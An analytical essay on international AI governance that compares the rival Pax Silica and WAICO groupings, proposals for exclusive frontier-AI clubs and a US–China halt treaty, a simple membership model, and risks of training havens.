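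Policy texts also tend to make governments seem to agree more than they do. Almost every organisation favours "trustworthy" AI, but the United States and China could both use the word while disagreeing about which country's suppliers deserve trust. A better comparison would cover specific commitments, such as who may buy chips or whose test results are accepted.

### Signatures that follow money

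A government may also sign because of aid or trade rather than because it shares the sponsor's views on AI. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that US aid to a developing country rose by an average of 59% when the country held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The extra aid largely disappeared when the country left the council, which suggests the United States was paying for influence over the country's votes.

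Trade can have a similar effect. Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps found that African and Latin American countries that traded more with China between 1992 and 2006 were more likely to vote with it on human rights at the UN. Many WAICO members borrow from China or sell it raw materials, so their signatures may partly reflect ties that long predate any proposal for an AI organisation. Similarly, the signatures of governments that joined Pax Silica while negotiating tariffs or arms sales with Washington may partly reflect their wider relationship with the United States.

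A country that signs in return for money can still be a reliable partner while the money continues, but a better offer from the other side could change its position. Support based on shared views about AI would probably last longer.

### How far blocs have formed

Two groups are now recruiting, and their memberships barely overlap. About 130 of the UN's 193 members, or two-thirds, including Egypt, Mexico, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, belong to neither.

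A bloc would also have to act together in several forums, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Of the other states that have joined Pax Silica, only Paraguay voted with the United States against the UN panel's members, and it did so before joining. India and the UAE meet China in BRICS every year. In November, both were among the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the others as Australia, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. None of the ten had joined WAICO, but ten states chosen at random would include no WAICO members about 11% of the time.

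Signatures and co-sponsorships suggest that governments have sorted themselves on AI roughly along pre-existing lines, most clearly among American allies and states under American sanctions. They do not show that most governments have chosen a side, or that those in one group avoid the other group's members elsewhere.

Southeast Asia is a good place to watch for change because both groups have recruited there. Singapore and the Philippines have joined Pax Silica. Five members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed the WAICO agreement at its founding, according to Sun Media's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026), and Brunei and Vietnam signed two weeks later. Thailand and Timor-Leste have joined neither group. CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) reports that ASEAN has no common position on the two groups.

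Singapore could become the second shared member. MDDI (2026) told parliament in September that the government had received an invitation to WAICO and was still considering it. Its minister, Josephine Teo, stressed that AI systems need to work together across borders because conflicting standards would hurt Singaporean companies. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, thinks joining could give the country more say over standards if WAICO turns out to be substantial and independent, according to a Sun Media article compiled from foreign press reports. Other analysts warned of American technology sanctions.

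Singapore's decision on whether to join WAICO would be more informative than most of the signatures collected so far. Singapore helped found Pax Silica, relies heavily on American technology and now knows that Washington has considered an ultimatum. If it joined anyway and kept its access to American chips, other governments would have good reason to think they could do the same. A refusal would be harder to interpret, since Singapore might fear the United States or doubt that WAICO will achieve much.

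## Whether an exclusive frontier club would split AI governance

Singapore can still hope to belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO, because neither organisation controls who may build AI. A club that licensed the training of frontier models would force a harder choice, since a government outside it could lose both the right to build the most capable systems and access to the chips it would need. No such club exists yet, but since 2023 several researchers and the head of one AI company have proposed versions of it. The proposals differ most on China's role.

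### Five designs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would qualify if its laws met minimum safety standards and its regulators enforced them. Members would refuse goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. In a stricter version, a country would keep its certificate only if it wrote these trade limits into law.

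Trager and his co-authors also sketched a licensing system for certified countries. Developers would need a licence to train a model using more than about 10^24 computing operations. Any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence. The training threshold is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations.

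In *Chips for Peace*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024), a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, proposes a club whose members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with poorer countries, and use export controls to stop non-members from undercutting members. He modelled the plan on Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Most other states could join if they accepted the rules.

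Hausenloy and colleagues (2023) propose a more drastic plan in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. A single secure laboratory would be the only place in the world allowed to train models using more than a set amount of computing power. *Taking control* (2023) makes a fuller case for this laboratory, which would hire researchers from many countries. The plan would shut out companies in member countries as well as those elsewhere.

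Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a coalition of democracies in an October 2024 essay. Its members would secure their supply chains, build powerful AI quickly and deny rivals chips and chip-making machines. They would seek military superiority, but also share AI's benefits with a growing number of countries in exchange for their support. Amodei hoped the remaining rivals would eventually prefer to accept the same bargain.

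Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, consider that kind of race too dangerous. Their paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations, and training above 10^22 would need approval. The halt could last for decades.

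| Proposal | Who would be in charge | Who could train frontier models | Who would be outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | A board of frontier and non-frontier states, with outside experts | Licensed developers in certified countries | Countries that fail certification |
| O'Keefe | The United States and its allies at first | Developers in member states that meet the safety standards | States that refuse the rules, and possibly non-democracies |
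| Hausenloy and colleagues | The governments behind one laboratory | That laboratory | Every other developer |
| Amodei | Democracies | Companies in those democracies | Rival autocracies |
| Scher and colleagues | A US–China council that could expand | Nobody, until it is safe | Most governments, from control of the treaty |

The two countries leading the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would give up frontier training themselves, so the treaty would not create an exclusive club in the usual sense. Only the power to run the agreement would be exclusive. The two countries would start as the only members of its Executive Council, on the reasoning that an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties have to consent.

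### A club with China or without it

If China were outside the club, other excluded states would have a strong patron. China already has competitive models and a chip industry, and WAICO would give it a ready-made organisation. O'Keefe expects his benefit-sharing programme to compete with Chinese offers that carry fewer conditions. He also accepts that his plan would be "seriously weakened" if China built an independent chip industry and was not admitted to the club. Threatening to withhold chips would have less effect on states that could buy them from China.

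Trade limits on AI products would also be hard to design. China exports more goods than any other country, and its factories increasingly use AI in design and production. A strict ban on goods whose supply chains involve uncertified AI would therefore cover much of what Germany or Japan imports from China. Governments would probably narrow the ban to AI products themselves, but then China would have less reason to comply.

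If the United States and China ran the club together, nobody outside could play the same role, because the two countries have most of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers. But the club would exclude many more governments, including each power's own partners. Britain, France and South Korea have serious AI developers that would need permission from Washington and Beijing. China would have to explain to WAICO's other members why it had helped restrict their right to develop AI, a right it endorsed in the 2025 BRICS statement.

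The closest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union drafted together during the Cold War. Other countries accepted it after the nuclear powers promised help with civilian nuclear energy and talks on disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out and built nuclear weapons but did not found a rival organisation. Later, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. If AI followed this pattern, a US–China club would face more trouble from a few defiant states and smugglers than from a second bloc.

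AI middle powers have more to bargain with than most countries did in 1968, because the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea provide parts of the chip supply chain that neither superpower can easily replace. Scher and colleagues would let the council expand to states with such leverage. Admitting them would take the countries best able to build an alternative out of the excluded group, while countries such as Egypt would stay outside with few ways to object.

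### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

The US and Chinese governments are still far from running anything together. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed limits on AI in Beijing in May 2026, but they signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

Their September meeting at the White House went further. Afterwards, the US announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council published almost the same two sentences but called the subject AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts, explains that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" instead. The difference is therefore probably just wording. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military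 crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators claimed the United States had wanted the talks because China was gaining ground, particularly after 28 countries joined it in Shanghai that July. This would fit the theory that a credible outside option improves a country's bargaining position. But the claim is flattering to China, and the United States had other reasons to talk, such as rapid progress in AI.

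US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next round in November would involve sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for keeping AI under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails" but did not define superintelligence (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

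The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

The September texts on AI commit the two governments only to talk and to warn each other. They do not limit training, create licences or place obligations on other countries. Competition over chips has continued. The United States tightened its chip controls around the time of the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect this to strain relations.

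Even so, the talks weaken the American demand that partners choose sides. Kazakhstan can reasonably ask why it should avoid a Chinese-led training body while the United States discusses AI incidents with China directly.

### A small model of who joins what

Some simple arithmetic shows why the number of excluded states matters. Suppose that joining the club is worth 5 to a state and that belonging to no group is worth nothing. Joining the rival is worth 1, plus 0.2 for each other member, since more members mean a larger market and more countries using the same standards. If *n* other states belong, the rival is worth

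1 + 0.2*n*

A state without an offer from the club joins the rival at once, because the rival is worth 1 even with no members. A state with an offer compares the rival's current value with the 5 it would get from the club. The two are equal when the rival has 20 members, and a twenty-first member raises the rival's value to 5.2.

Suppose there are 40 states, and each can belong to only one group. If the club invites 25, the other 15 form the rival. An invited state would get only 4 by switching, so invited states stay. If the club invites 15, the other 25 form the rival, and switching is worth 6. Members start to leave the club, and each departure makes the rival more attractive to those that remain.

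| Change to the model | Size of the rival at which invited states become indifferent |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| A rich patron raises the rival's starting value from 1 to 3 | 10 |
| The rival has no patron and starts at 0 | 25, and no state gains by joining first |
| The club imposes a penalty of 1 on everyone outside it | 25 |
| Access to chips raises the club's value from 5 to 8 | 35 |
| States may belong to both | Never |

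A club without China is more likely to produce a second bloc, mainly because China could be its patron. Whether states can belong to both blocs matters as much as the patron does. If they can, the rival may grow even larger, but no state has to leave the club to join it. This is why the AIIB attracted American allies without the World Bank losing a member.

The club's admission rules can affect whether states without an offer join a rival. Suppose a state that stays out of the rival has a chance *q* of entering the club later, so that waiting is worth 5*q*. Joining an empty rival is worth 1, so the state waits if its chance of admission is above 20%. Once the rival has ten members, joining is worth 3, and the chance must be above 60%. With 20 members, joining is worth as much as certain admission to the club. A promise to widen the club is therefore most useful before a rival has formed.

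Shared benefits follow the same pattern. A benefit worth slightly more than 1 would keep an excluded state out of a rival group with no members, but it would have to exceed 3 once the rival had ten members. The benefit would also have to depend on the state staying out of the rival, because one it received whichever group it joined would not affect its choice unless it replaced something the rival was offering.

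In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a better-known kind of club, for climate policy. Members would adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. In Nordhaus's simulations, agreements without penalties achieved very little. Tariffs of a few per cent brought in nearly every region when the required carbon price was $25 a ton, but at $100 a ton many regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff.

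Nordhaus's tariff works because any country can avoid it by adopting the carbon price. If a frontier AI club chose its members, excluded states could not avoid its penalty this way. In the model, an excluded state incurs the penalty of 1 whether or not it joins the rival club, so the penalty gives it no reason to stay out. The countries in Nordhaus's analysis also had no rival climate club to join. Trager and colleagues' plan is closest to Nordhaus's design, because a country could in principle earn a certificate by changing its laws.

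The model's numbers are invented, and real states would not all add the same value to a rival. Japan would add far more than Dominica, and the thirtieth member would probably add less than the third. WAICO had 29 members on its first day, and Pax Silica's members did not leave to join it, so WAICO must be worth much less to them than the model's rival would be with 29 members.

### Acting quickly or including everyone

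Trager and colleagues expect that a small club could be set up faster, and that aligned states would share sensitive information more readily and trust one another's judgement more. They also point out that if the club's members are ready to go ahead alone, reluctant governments in wider talks have a reason to reach a broader agreement. The drawback they give is that other states would be less likely to see the club's standards as legitimate or follow them.

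Anti-money-laundering rules show that a club can widen successfully. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989. In 2000 the task force published a list of 15 uncooperative countries and territories, including Russia. Russia changed its laws, left the list in 2002 and became a member the following year. By late 2006 the list was empty, and in 2007 China joined the task force. More than 200 jurisdictions have now committed to its standards.

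The G7 countries also started the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to limit missile exports. It now has 35 members. China applied in 2004 but is still outside. Members admit newcomers by consensus, so a single government can keep a rival out.

The task force is the more encouraging example, though its circumstances were unusually favourable. Its standards were public, listed countries badly needed access to Western banks, and no other financial system could replace those banks. A frontier AI club might have similar power while its members controlled advanced chips, but it would probably lose that power soon after China could export such chips in large numbers.

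*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of other international regimes to compare one central institution with several separate ones. A central body has more political power and avoids duplicated work, which helps small countries that can't follow many negotiations. But it may be slow to create and hard to change. Strict rules would also reduce participation, because many governments will not sign up to them.

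An exclusive club chooses strict rules and few members, and the states it excludes may set up other arrangements. Cihon and his co-authors did not consider such fragmentation wholly bad, since separate institutions sometimes learn to coordinate without a central authority. They thought a badly designed central body could be worse than several separate ones. This warning applies strongly to a US–China council, which could act quickly with only two members but would probably collapse if either left.

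### Havens for unlicensed training

Exclusion could create havens, countries where a developer can train a model that the club would have refused to license. A government outside the club has no duty to inspect data centres and might welcome the investment. The risk depends on how many chips the country has.

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, training a model that requires 10^24 operations would take about 29,000 chip-days. That is about a month on 1,000 chips, seven hours on 100,000 (the number planned at Ekibastuz in Kazakhstan), or five years on 16.

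Scher and colleagues propose putting any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover projects far smaller than national ones. It would also require inspectors in every country to find chips that companies already own. An export ban can't do this because it only affects new sales.

The limit would become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the computing needed would fall 27-fold in three years, and the same 16 chips could match today's five-year run in about ten weeks. They therefore want to restrict algorithm research as well as chips. Excluded states would find limits on research even more intrusive than limits on chips.

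The agreement relies on export controls and sanctions against states outside it, and as a last resort its members could disrupt a dangerous project. A government that feared these measures might sign, as intended, but it might also hide its chips or ask a nuclear-armed ally for protection. Such protection would be easier to find if China were also outside the agreement.

A country with weak regulators can be a haven even inside the club, and a more useful one than an excluded country because it can import chips legally. A careless member with several large data centres is more dangerous than an excluded government with none. Trager and colleagues would therefore assess whether a country can reliably enforce its rules, not just whether it has passed them. The organisation they propose would also monitor companies directly for governments that lacked the staff.

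### Rivals that lack frontier chips

If the club's members kept most of the advanced chips, a rival group's rules would probably matter less to safety, because developers under those rules would be unlikely to train the most dangerous models first. Having fewer chips would also limit how many copies of a model the rival group's members could run and how many experiments their researchers could try.

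The protection appears to be only partial, since China's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models despite the country's much smaller share of computing power. Trager and colleagues note that running a model takes much less computing power than training it. So once a developer publishes a model's parameters, far more people can use the model than could have built it, including people in the club's own countries.

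A rival with fewer chips would therefore affect who builds a dangerous capability first less than how soon everybody has it. If Chinese open-weight models are six months behind, the club's members have six months after each advance to patch software, prepare hospitals or warn companies. They would have less time if they slowed down to make their own models safer.

In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States continued at half speed, its lead would last a year, assuming Chinese progress did not slow as well. An agreement that included China but was not enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years before the next country caught up. Including China would give safety researchers several times as much time as excluding it.

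This is a strong argument for Chinese membership if the main danger comes from systems that nobody can control. It is weaker if the main danger is that an autocracy gains a decisive military advantage, because a shared halt would give up the American lead, a drawback Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Much of the disagreement between their plan and Amodei's is about which danger is greater, and the answer determines which states a club should admit.

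Chinese agencies' discussions about foreign downloads suggest that China may also want some limits of its own, though perhaps for commercial rather than safety reasons. If China stopped publishing its best models, a rival group would spread dangerous capabilities more slowly, but its members would have less reason to belong.

### Making a rival less attractive

The easiest remedy is to publish entry criteria. An excluded government could then see what it must change, and it would have some hope of admission if the criteria concerned conduct. A government can pass a licensing law or accept inspectors within a few years, but it cannot quickly become a democracy or an American ally. O'Keefe has not settled whether non-democracies could join, and his plan would be more persuasive to Vietnam or the UAE if he had.

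Meeting the criteria also has to bring a country some benefit. Trager and colleagues expect that certification would be necessary but not sufficient for buying advanced chips, because exporting governments could still refuse for other reasons. A country could then comply and still get no chips. A guaranteed quota for certified countries would solve this, though the United States would have to give up some of its discretion over export licences.

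The club would give up even less by offering observer seats, but these do little on their own. An observer hears discussions and may influence technical details, but it gets no vote and no chips. WAICO also admits observers, so the club would only be matching its rival. Full seats for countries without frontier developers would be a better offer, and Trager and colleagues include them in their plan. The International Atomic Energy Agency already reserves some board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, while its wider membership elects other countries by region.

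Sharing the benefits of AI with excluded states could matter more to them than membership in the club. O'Keefe suggests offering a choice of cheap access to frontier models, help with adapting them, reserved computing power, training or cash. He notes that some people in developing countries feel nuclear benefit-sharing fell short of its promises, and he wants recipients to shape the AI programme from the start.

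O'Keefe warns that a country might accept chips or model parameters and then leave the agreement, so the club should prefer benefits it can withdraw, such as access through an American cloud company. But a government that worries about losing access will prefer benefits it can keep, and Chinese open-weight models already meet that need. The club could reduce this conflict by publishing older models it considered safe and by promising long notice before cutting anyone off.

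Mutual recognition of safety tests would let developers work across both groups. If the club accepted a rival group's tests for less dangerous models, states would lose less by belonging to the rival group, and a split would do less damage. Each group would still want to check the other's results for the most dangerous models. Similarly, the UN's aviation agency audits every country's safety oversight, but the United States also makes its own assessments and can bar a country's airlines.

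Recognising each other's frontier licences would take far more trust than Washington and Beijing have now. They could start with the testing methods that Bessent wanted to share and a common form for reporting incidents. Neither step would require them to give up chips or models, and both governments could invite other countries to use the same methods.
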